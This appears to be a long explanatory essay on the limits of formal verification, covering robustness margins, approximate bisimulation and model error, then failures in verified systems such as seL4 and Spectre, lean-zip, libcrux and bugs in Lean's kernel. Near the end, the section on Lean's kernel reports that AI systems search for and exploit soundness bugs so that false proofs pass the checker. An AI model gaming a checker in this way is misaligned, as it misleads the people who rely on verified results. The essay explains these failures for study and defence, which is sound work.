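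Each formula is either true or false of a given behaviour, but the language also has a quantitative semantics, which assigns the behaviour a margin. The margin of a basic condition is the value of h. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest margin over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive margin means that the behaviour meets the requirement, and a negative margin means it doesn't. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) point out in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* that if the margin is zero, an infinitesimal change can alter the verdict. A car with a gap of exactly 35 m has a margin of zero because it stops just as it touches the obstacle, so any weakness in the brakes makes it fail.

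Suppose instead that the car starts 38 m from the obstacle and stops 3 m short. It must also come within 5 m of the obstacle at some point in the first ten seconds to let a passenger out. The smallest distance to the obstacle is 3 m, so the margin of "always at a distance of at least zero" is 3 m, and the margin of "eventually within 5 m" is 5 − 3 = 2 m. The whole requirement joins the two with "and", so its margin is the smaller of the two, 2 m.

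Margins are useful because a small change in behaviour changes them only a little. Let ε be the largest difference, at any moment, between the modelled behaviour and the real one. Let K be a Lipschitz constant for h, meaning that h changes by at most K per unit of change in the state. Then the real margin is at least the modelled margin minus Kε.

Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, starting from the basic conditions. Each value of h changes by at most Kε, and reversing its sign does not enlarge the change. If every number in a list changes by at most Kε, the list's minimum and maximum also change by at most Kε. Every formula in the language combines these operations, so the bound holds for every formula.

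In the passenger example, K is 1. If the real car always stays within 1.5 m of its modelled position, the margin is at least 0.5 m, so the proof about the model also applies to the car. If the difference can reach 2.5 m, the calculation gives −0.5 m, and the proof no longer shows that the real car satisfies the requirement, although it might.

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a more general form of the rule, in which an error of ε lowers a measure of performance by at most Hε^γ for some constants H and γ. For margins, γ is 1. In the stopping example, a 1% error did so much damage because the impact speed depends on the square root of the error, so γ is ½.

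Qin and colleagues also allow for errors in timing. If the real car does what the model predicts but 0.1 s late, it can be up to 2 m from its predicted position at 20 m/s. If a signal changes by at most V units per second, their bound replaces the constant 1 with 1 + V. For the car, V is 20, so a timing error of up to 0.1 s together with a position error of up to 0.1 m can reduce its margin by at most 2.1 m.

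A margin can also show that a system is safe between the tested speeds, if the engineer knows how fast the margin can change with speed. For the car with brakes of 8 m/s², the required gap changes by at most 3 m for each 1 m/s, at speeds up to 20 m/s. If simulations at every whole number of metres per second leave at least 1.5 m to spare, then every speed in between is safe too, because it lies within 0.5 m/s of a simulated speed. Das and colleagues use the same method to cover infinitely many sizes of disturbance with a finite number of calculations.

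Das and colleagues aim to find how large an error a system can tolerate. In one example, an autonomous car and a fire truck approach a crossing at right angles and must stay at least 3 m apart for ten seconds. They calculated that the car meets this specification as long as the disturbance to its velocity is at most 2.09 m/s. In a simulation with a disturbance of 3 m/s, the vehicles collided. The 2.09 m/s figure is a lower bound on what the car can tolerate, so disturbances between the two values may or may not be safe. The calculation also uses a linearised model of the car, which replaces curved relationships with straight lines, so the tolerance must also cover the error from that simplification.

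### Bounding the distance between two systems

All these results need a value for ε. If the model and the more accurate system are both mathematical descriptions, approximate bisimulation can supply one.

Computer scientists use ordinary bisimulation, an exact relation between two systems, to replace a large system with a smaller one. Each system is a set of states with permitted steps between them, and each state has an observable output, such as a speed or a warning light. A bisimulation pairs states of the two systems so that paired states have identical outputs. Whenever either system takes a step from a paired state, the other must be able to take a step so that their new states are also paired. If the starting states are paired, both systems can produce exactly the same sequences of outputs, so a proof that one is safe also proves that the other is safe.

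This exactness suits programs better than physical machines. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) call exact relations "restrictive and not robust" when real-valued measurements are involved. For example, two cars whose speeds differ by a millionth of a metre per second are not bisimilar. Girard and Pappas therefore require only that the outputs of paired states lie within a distance ε of each other, and they keep the same rule about matching steps. When ε is zero, their definition is the same as the exact relation for a large class of systems.

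For example, such a relation can connect a model of a car's cruise control to the real car. In the model, the target speed is 20 m/s, and the controller changes the speed at a rate of half the remaining difference from the target per second. The real car has the same controller, but wind and small slopes may add or subtract up to 0.1 m/s² at any moment. The relation pairs each modelled speed with all real speeds within 0.2 m/s of it. When the real and modelled speeds differ by 0.2 m/s, the controller reduces that difference at 0.1 m/s², and the wind and slopes can at most cancel the reduction. The two speeds therefore stay paired for the whole journey, and ε is 0.2 m/s. If someone proves that the modelled speed never exceeds 24.7 m/s, the real car never exceeds 24.9 m/s and keeps to a limit of 25 m/s.

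The bound covers only the output the engineer chose to compare. A constant speed error of 0.2 m/s puts the real car 20 m from its modelled position after 100 seconds, so a model that is close to the real car for a requirement about speed limits can be far from it for one about position.

Complicated systems have too many pairs of states to list. Girard and Pappas describe the exact distance as the outcome of a game in which one player chooses steps to drive the outputs apart and the other responds to keep them together. Solving the game is often too hard, so they also use bisimulation functions. Such a function assigns each pair of states a number at least as large as the difference between their outputs, and the responding player can always prevent that number from rising. The difference can therefore never exceed the number assigned to the starting pair.

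*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) applies the relation to machines whose states vary continuously. The aim is to find a model that is approximately equivalent to the original machine but has a countable set of states, meaning that they can be listed one after another. Methods designed for computer programs can then be applied to physical equipment.

For safety, matching in one direction is enough, as long as the model can follow everything the real system does. Whether the matching goes one way or both, the relation can bound the distance between a simple model and a detailed one, but bounding the distance between the detailed model and an actual car requires measurements.

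### How model error grows with time

The cruise control keeps the speed error bounded because it pushes the speed back towards the target. Many systems have no such tendency, so a small error in the model makes its predictions increasingly inaccurate.

Let r be the largest error in the modelled rate of change. For a position, r is an error in velocity. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which means that two states one unit apart change at rates that differ by at most L. The modelled and real systems start in the same state, and z is the distance between them. New error enters at a rate of at most r, and the existing error adds at most Lz, so z grows at a rate of at most Lz + r. Solving this gives

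z(t) ≤ (r/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With r = 0.1 m/s and L = 1 per second, the bound is 0.17 m after one second and 14.7 m after five. If the two systems also start slightly apart, that initial distance can grow by a factor of up to e^(Lt).

In a contracting system, two behaviours that start apart move closer together. If the distance z between them shrinks at a rate of at least cz when there is no model error, then z can never exceed r/c. The table compares the two cases with a third, in which errors add up without growing or shrinking. In all three, r is 0.1 m/s.

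| Time | Errors may feed on themselves, L = 1 per second | Errors only add up | Contracting system, c = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.17 m | 0.10 m | 0.06 m |
| 5 s | 14.7 m | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| 10 s | 2,203 m | 1.00 m | 0.10 m |

The exponential formula is an upper limit, and the real error may be far smaller. The constant L measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, but not the direction of the change. A system that moves away from a point at a rate equal to its distance from that point has L = 1, and so does a system that moves toward the point at that rate. The formula gives both the same bound, although only the first drifts far from its model. An engineer who knows that a system is contracting can get a tighter bound by using that fact in the proof.

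Combining this bound with the rule for margins shows how long a prediction stays useful. Suppose the modelled car has a margin of 3 m, and K and L are both 1. With r = 0.1 m/s, the error bound reaches 3 m after 3.4 seconds, when the guarantee ends. A model ten times as accurate extends the guarantee only to 5.7 seconds. In a system of this kind, measuring the model's parameters more accurately extends the guarantee very little, and adding a controller that corrects errors as they arise is usually more effective.

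Duhem's own example was a case where no measurement could be accurate enough to support a prediction. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard had studied a particle that slides without friction over a surface shaped like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretched out to infinity. Some paths stay near the head forever and others run off along a horn, and arbitrarily small changes in the starting position and velocity can turn one kind into the other. Duhem concluded that physicists could never use a deduction about which kind of path a real particle would follow, and suspected that the same might be true of whether the planets will always stay near the sun. As Fletcher notes, predicting the kind of path is a qualitative prediction, so the difficulty is not limited to exact positions. It does depend on asking about all future time, since the particle's path over the next few seconds may be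 quite predictable.

Errors can also grow when engineers connect components. In *Towards composition of conformant systems*, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) consider a verified controller and machine in a feedback loop, where each one's output is the other's input. If an engineer replaces the controller with one that behaves almost identically, the small deviation changes the machine's output, which then goes back into the controller. In the simplest case, each trip round the loop multiplies an error ε by a factor g. If g is less than 1, the total error is at most ε + gε + g²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − g). This bound is 2ε when g = 0.5 and 10ε when g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Abbas and Fainekos prove a result of this type, called a small-gain theorem, for a broad class of systems, including those that switch between modes.

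### Switching thresholds

The growth formula assumes that nearby states change at similar rates. This assumption fails in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Abbas and colleagues describe such a system as a set of modes, each with its own equations, and a set of guards, which are conditions that trigger a jump from one mode to another. Two states on opposite sides of a guard can be arbitrarily close and still follow different equations.

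A car is approaching a traffic light at 20 m/s when the light turns amber. It needs 35 m to stop, so its controller brakes if the stop line is at least 35 m away and otherwise drives on. One car is 35.01 m away and brakes, while another is 34.99 m away and continues. Three seconds later the first has travelled 35 m and the second 60 m. They would end up just as far apart if they had started a millimetre apart on either side of the 35 m threshold, so no value of L describes the controller.

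The specification may still hold for both cars. If the amber light lasts three seconds, a car up to 60 m away can cross the line before it turns red. Between 35 m and 60 m, the car can either stop or continue, so a controller with its threshold at 47.5 m can misjudge the distance by up to 12.5 m without harm. If the amber light lasted only 1.75 seconds, the ranges for stopping and continuing would meet at exactly 35 m, and the slightest misjudgement there could put a car over the line on red. The practical remedy is to allow either choice in the model anywhere near the threshold and prove the specification for both. This over-approximates the controller, and the proof succeeds only if the designers have left enough overlap between the two ranges.

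Switches also make a model harder to compare with the real system when they happen at slightly different times. Suppose brake pressure rises suddenly after 0.50 s in the model and after 0.52 s in the real car, giving a deceleration of 8 m/s² in both. The two graphs look nearly identical, but for 0.02 s the decelerations differ by the full 8 m/s², so comparing them at equal times makes the systems appear far apart.

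Abbas and colleagues therefore use two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Two behaviours are close if every point on one has a counterpart on the other that differs by less than τ in time and less than ε in value and comes after the same number of switches. With τ = 0.03 s, the two braking curves are very close. This definition matches what engineers usually mean by similar behaviour, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If the deceleration must be at least 7 m/s² from 0.50 s onwards, the model satisfies the requirement with a margin of 1, but the car violates it with a margin of −7. If the requirement begins at 0.55 s, both satisfy it, so a specification with some slack in its timing can hold despite a delay that causes a stricter one to fail.

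### Flipped bits

Digital systems present a more basic difficulty, because closeness may have no useful meaning in them. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that computing has "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand". He defended the claim against a challenge in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, where he took the smallest possible change to be the inversion of one bit in a computer's memory.

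Suppose a car stores the distance to an obstacle in centimetres, as a 16-bit binary number. At 35 m the number is 3,500. Flipping the last bit changes it to 3,501, which hardly matters. Flipping the first bit changes it to 36,268, and the controller then acts as if the obstacle were 363 m away.

No way of storing the whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 in 32 bits can make every single-bit error small. The patterns for the smallest and largest numbers differ in at most 32 bits, so inverting those bits one at a time turns one number into the other in at most 32 steps. Together the steps must cover the whole range, so at least one of them changes the stored number by more than 134 million.

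Errors in program instructions can do even more harm, since one changed bit can turn a command to brake into a different one. Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers calculate with fractions, are tiny by comparison, but they can also change a decision when a value is close to a threshold.

Dijkstra's argument rules out a guarantee based on the distance between stored values, but not one based on the number of faults. Some computer memory stores extra bits with each block of data, which let the hardware correct any single inverted bit in the block. A proof can then assume at most one fault per block instead of none, and it holds for every run that meets this condition. Two faults in the same block would still violate the assumption, and their effect could be as large as before. Engineers therefore need to know how often faults in the digital parts of a system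 violate the assumption, because even a small violation can have a large effect.

### The cost of wider bounds

Each of these methods makes a theorem less fragile by making it cover more cases. The designer has to satisfy all of those cases, so the system behaves more cautiously than its real circumstances require, which is called conservatism. The car that leaves 43.2 m for possible errors in speed, reaction and braking will usually stop with several metres to spare.

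If the error bounds are too wide, no proof is possible. Suppose a robot must stay inside a lane 2 m wide and can stray up to 0.3 m from its modelled position. The designer keeps the modelled position at least 0.3 m from each edge, which leaves a strip 1.4 m wide. If the error bound is more than 1 m, no strip remains and no controller passes the check, even though a real robot might stay in the lane. The stopping theorem fails in the same way if the assumed range of decelerations extends to zero, because then no gap is long enough.

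*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) presents a method for constructing controllers automatically. The method designs a controller for an approximate model, then converts it into one that is provably correct for the original system. The paper also estimates how far the resulting controller falls short of the most permissive safe controller, which forbids only what it must. A designer can use this estimate to judge whether a finer model would be worth the extra computation.

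Sometimes the conservatism comes from the method of calculation and has little to do with the machine. Das and colleagues calculated in two ways how much disturbance an electric motor could tolerate while its current and speed stayed within safe limits. A method that took account of the motor's natural damping gave 0.2089. A cruder method replaced the numbers in the motor's equations with their absolute values, which discards the information that errors die away, and gave about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, a figure about 900 million times smaller. An engineer with only the cruder figure would conclude that the motor could tolerate practically no disturbance.

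The tolerance also depends on what the motor has to do. A second specification required the current and speed to reach a small target region between 15 and 20 seconds after the start. The better method gave a tolerance of 0.0187 for this specification, less than a tenth of the tolerance for staying within the safe limits. Das and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random disturbances of the permitted size, and all of them met both specifications. Random disturbances seldom push in the worst direction at every moment, so these runs are only weak evidence about the extreme cases the bounds are meant to cover.

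For nonlinear systems, Das and colleagues analyse a linearised version near a resting point and treat everything it leaves out as an additional disturbance. They subtract the largest possible size of that disturbance from the tolerance, which makes the linearised version an approximation with a known error bound. But the omitted part grows with the square of the distance from the resting point, so doubling the distance quadruples the deduction, which soon uses up the whole tolerance. The method then gives no guarantee, even if the system is still safe.

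## Where verified software has failed

Most assumptions in proofs about software, such as a correct compiler, either hold or fail outright, so error bounds do little to protect these proofs. Engineers need to know which assumptions tend to be false, and the faults found in verified software give some evidence.

### What seL4's proofs take for granted

The kernel of an operating system controls the computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. The developers of the seL4 kernel have proved that its C code implements an abstract specification, and on some processors the proof extends to the compiled binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which these proofs apply to a real computer:

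| Part of the trusted base | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a valid starting state |
| Hardware | Nobody has tampered with it, and it behaves as the formal model predicts |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect what the kernel does |
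| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition that keeps memory behaving normally while the kernel runs |
| Devices with direct memory access | They are absent, or they never overwrite the kernel |
| Side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak |

The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that Isabelle, their proof checker, checked these proofs correctly. They consider both much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions in the table.

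Such a list makes the trusted base manageable. Someone relying on seL4 can review 340 lines of assembly by hand, and either leave out devices that write directly to memory or verify their drivers. The list can also get shorter, because the proofs no longer depend on the compiler where an automatic tool verifies its output. But not every property holds on every processor, so seL4 also publishes a list of verified configurations.

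The side-channel assumption is unusual because the developers know it is false. They write: "We know this not to be the case." Suppose the kernel forbids two programs from communicating, and the first program holds a secret bit. If the bit is 1, the first program reads a large block of its own memory, which pushes the second program's data out of the cache, a small, fast memory that both use. The second program then times its own reads, and slow reads indicate that the bit is 1. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, so the kernel has enforced all its access rules, but the secret has still leaked.

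Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, uses timing channels. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and executing them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can induce wrong guesses that make the processor read secret data, then recover the data by timing memory accesses.

The seL4 confidentiality theorem remains true despite Spectre, because its model contains no timing channels. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity also still hold, because they never used the side-channel assumption. However, Spectre breaks the practical guarantee that a user would most naturally take "confidentiality" to mean.

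*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an attempt to close the gap. The kernel can give each program its own part of a cache, or it can empty the cache before switching programs and then wait until a fixed time, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. Qian Ge tested this on x86 and Arm processors and found that they lacked instructions for emptying several of the relevant components. Sison's group at UNSW Sydney is therefore working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on any hardware that meets a new contract, and an experimental RISC-V processor now has the missing features. The proof is unfinished, and it will still assume that the hardware meets the contract, but manufacturers can try to make that assumption true, unlike the old one, which was false.

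Sison also reports a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. Programmers learn what seL4's system calls do from its reference manual, which is in English. The proofs show that the C code implements the abstract specification, but nobody had proved that the specification behaves as the manual describes, so programmers who trust the manual are relying on more than the proofs cover. This is hard to prove for a call that waits for a signal from another program, because any number of unrelated events can happen in the kernel before the call returns. Sison's group has nearly finished the proofs for a few such calls. No one has reported a failure from this gap.

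### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

The seL4 list shows where faults could occur, and *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines where they were found in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive the loss of one. A protocol keeps the copies consistent, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

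| System | What it implements | Lines of code and proof | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos, a protocol for agreeing on the order of requests | 34,000 | 1 in the specification, 3 in verification tools |
| Verdi | Raft, another such protocol | 54,000 | 8 in the shim layer |
| Chapar | A data store that shows causes before their effects | 20,000 | 3 in the shim layer, 1 in a specification |

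The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues read the source code and documentation, listed what the verified parts assumed, and guessed where those assumptions might be wrong. They then ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, along with bugs known from unverified systems. The search took more than eight months.

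Of the 16 bugs, 11 were in the shim layer or the libraries and runtime beneath it, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim layer was written as if one read from the network would return a client's whole request, although the operating system may deliver it in pieces. It also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed data. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied an old update again and overwrote a newer one.

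One of Verdi's crashes happened inside code generated from a verified function. The function lists the log entries a server has missed, and calls itself once for each entry. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the calls used up the memory reserved for them. The function's logic was correct, but its proof treated memory as unlimited, which is an idealisation like the car that reacts instantly.

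The two specification bugs caused no wrong results in the existing programs, but they could have let wrong programs pass. IronFleet's code had a mechanism to stop the server from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the mechanism. IronFleet's developers denied that this was a bug, saying they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not require each request to be carried out at most once. Both sides agreed on what the theorem covered, so the disagreement is about what users are entitled to expect.

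The most alarming fault was in IronFleet's build tool, which ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover crashed, the tool read a line reporting no errors and stopped before the line about the crash. It then accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". IronFleet's distribution included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so this could happen even if the user did nothing unusual.

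Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, despite searching for them specifically. They attribute this to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. Shim code, which is often only a few hundred lines that each project writes for itself, has no such protection. A testing toolkit aimed at the shim code, specifications and tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

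### lean-zip: a flaw below the proof and one beside it

Fonseca and colleagues searched largely by hand. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a similar search that a programmer ran with an AI agent in 2026. The programmer examined lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

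The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent, an instance of Anthropic's AI model Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs and check for crashes. The fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two flaws elsewhere.

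One bug was in the unverified archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could crash the program if its header listed a size of several exabytes.

The other flaw was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits and start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting adjacent memory. The flaw affected all versions of Lean at the time, and a crafted ZIP file could trigger it through the same unchecked header.

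The 105 million fuzzing runs are better evidence about memory safety than about the round-trip theorem. The fuzzers checked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system largely prevents even in programs that have not been proved correct. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker would send a specially crafted file instead, so the theorem would not apply to the attack even if the runtime had no bugs.

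### The dispute over libcrux

In both of these studies, the flaws were outside the verified code. In February 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi began publishing flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified, and the messaging app Signal uses hpke-rs. These flaws were a harder test of the claim that proofs hold up wherever people apply them.

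In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal because some versions of the code put bytes in the wrong order. Another was in hpke-rs, which numbered messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the library reused numbers that must be unique, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

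The other four were in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, explains three of them, all concerning ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. ("CE Labs" is Symbolic Software's name for Cryspen.)

The first was a rounding error. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding correctly requires adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right constant for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. With d = 1, an input of 0 therefore gave 832 instead of 0. The second was a missing conversion, so the specification added polynomials in two incompatible representations. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always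 fit in a single bit.

In the two cases where the specification was wrong, the code was right and so could not have matched it. Anyone who tried to complete the proof would have failed and discovered the error, although Symbolic Software argues that a completed proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. The false lemma could not have passed a real check either. All three errors survived because of a mistaken assumption that somebody had run the proofs. The build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, some of which were slow to run, and Symbolic Software found no automated script that ever turned the slow checks on.

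Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings before Symbolic Software published the errors in specifications and proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, that Cryspen documented which modules it had verified, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, while users had more often found bugs in the unverified C code around it, which agrees with Fonseca and colleagues' findings.

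Part of the dispute is over what "verified code" means. If it means the program that users run, the two specification errors do not contradict Bhargavan, since that program was correct. On two factual points, however, the evidence favours Kobeissi. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped slow proofs by default. Cryspen's documentation also listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, while a comment in the file gave it a weaker status. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cryspen sells high-assurance software and Symbolic Software sells audits.

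Cryspen has accepted some of the criticism. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Cryspen now promises in its *Security Policy* to issue a public advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

Kobeissi then examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of its proof checker. If the translation changes what a program does, the proof is about a different program. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi built five examples of Rust code that contained a security flaw but compiled, passed its tests and went through hax without a warning. The flaws were deliberate, so the examples show that hax can hide a flaw, but not that this has happened by accident.

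One remedy is to prove theorems about the machine code itself, so that neither the translator nor the compiler has to be trusted. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) did this for the library that implements Signal's protocol. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes each instruction, and an error in them could be as serious as the wrong constant in libcrux. Nobody will read the 6.5 million lines of proof, so confidence in them depends on the program that checked them.

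### False proofs that the checker accepted

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every proof. The bugs allowed someone to prove anything, including 0 = 1. Lean's kernel is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files may contain small programs that run while Lean reads them, usually to help construct proofs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program of this kind could trick the kernel if both ran in the same process. Such programs could already cheat in cruder ways, so people who receive proofs from strangers are supposed to use a separate tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

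The second bug was more serious because even comparator did not catch it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, according to Lean's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

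When a user defines a new type of data, Lean 4's kernel must check that every part of the definition makes sense. The kernel skipped this check for certain parameters that a definition mentions but never uses. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains how an attacker could use such a parameter to hide an expression that treated a value of one type as if it had another. The attacker also needed two different expressions with the same hash, a short number that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. Brossard combined these to produce a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and proved 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

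An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to write such a definition and find the matching hashes by accident. The danger comes from people who want a false proof accepted, and from AI systems that search for anything the checker will accept. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The seL4 developers consider errors in the checker the least of a user's worries, which is reasonable for proofs they wrote themselves but less so for proofs from an untrusted source. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle, which checks seL4's proofs, and in many other systems.

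The Lean developers explain that Kumar's false disproof got past both checkers by exploiting one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed. A second checker still helps against accidental errors, because an error would have to get past both checkers at the same point, which is unlikely if different people wrote them. But an attacker who can study both programs needs only one bug in each, and can exploit both in the same proof. Adding more checkers makes such an attack harder, but the probabilities of fooling each one can't simply be multiplied as if they were independent.

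A later bug, still present in the version of Lean released in August, shows the benefit of running several checkers more clearly. It again relied on matching hashes. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* gives results for 18 checkers, counting different versions separately. Twelve reject the false proof, including nanoda and the corrected official kernel, and four accept it, including an older version of the official kernel. Anyone who had run several checkers would have seen them disagree. This matters for proofs too long for any person to read, such as the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts at about 17 million lines.

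Sometimes users enlarge the trusted base themselves. Lean has an option that speeds up a proof by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text function whose compiled code and mathematical definition gave different answers. With the option turned on, this mismatch made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of axioms for the proof contained an extra entry showing that it relied on compiled code, but someone who looked only for the tick that marks a finished proof would have missed it.

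An error in a proof checker takes much less work to deal with than a wrong specification or a processor that leaks information. Once the checker is corrected, the owner of a proof can run the proof through it again, and if it passes, nothing else needs to change.

### Why the bug counts do not give a failure rate

The three software studies found 31 faults: 16 in the distributed systems, two around lean-zip and 13 in Cryspen's libraries. Of these, 22 were in unverified code, libraries or runtimes; six were in specifications or proofs; and three were in verification tools. None was a logical error in code whose proof had been completed and run. This is good evidence that engineers should look first at the code that connects a verified program to its surroundings, then check that the specification is right and that the proofs really run.

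The proportions are less reliable, because they partly reflect where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues chose not to examine the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so they could not have found anything like Spectre or the Lean bugs. Kobeissi chose to study flaws that had escaped verification. Verification's successes are also harder to see than its failures. While verifying their code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, Apple's engineers found that an early version was missing a step. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that the step mattered only in rare cases, that ordinary testing would probably have missed the bug, and that Apple fixed it before release. People outside Apple know about the bug only because the company published an account of its work.

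Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs and found 555 bugs, 12 of them in the protocols. They warn against comparing this total with the one for verified systems, because the unverified systems have far more features and users, and because their bugs came from users' reports rather than a deliberate search. The contrast between 12 protocol bugs and none in the verified systems is also weaker evidence for verification than it seems. Eight of the 12 were in Cassandra, a database with 374,000 lines of code, and LogCabin, a small unverified system that uses the same protocol as Verdi, had only one protocol bug that year.

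A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as hours run or requests handled, and none of these studies has one. The research prototypes had hardly any users, while Cryspen's code runs in an app with many millions. Fuzzers ran lean-zip 105 million times, but they chose inputs to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often ordinary files would cause a failure. The rate can also change even if the software doesn't. Verdi's stack overflow might never occur in normal use, because few servers fall half a million requests behind, but an attacker who knew about it could try to trigger it every day.

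## When someone searches for the excluded case

A rare failure does little harm if it happens only by chance, but it can do a great deal if someone can cause it at will. Suppose an assumption behind a proof is false for one input in a million. A user who processes 1,000 ordinary inputs a day will meet a failure about once in three years. An opponent with a copy of the system can try inputs in private. If a fraction p of all inputs violate the assumption, the chance of finding at least one of them in n random tries is

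1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is one in a million, a million tries have a 63% chance of finding the excluded case, and a fast computer may need only minutes to make them. Once the opponent finds an input that triggers it, they can send that input repeatedly, and the system will fail every time.

Opponents seldom guess at random, because they can study the system and work out where its exceptions lie. They can also cause exceptions that never occur naturally. For example, a car's designers may assume that nobody points a laser at its camera. Ten years of ordinary driving might never violate that assumption, but anyone with a laser can. A low natural failure rate is therefore poor evidence that a system will withstand an opponent. It matters more whether the opponent can reach any exception, and how hard one is to find. Optimisers, which are programs that try many designs and keep whichever scores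 best, can also find exceptions, even if nobody intends them to.

### Adding numbers in a different order

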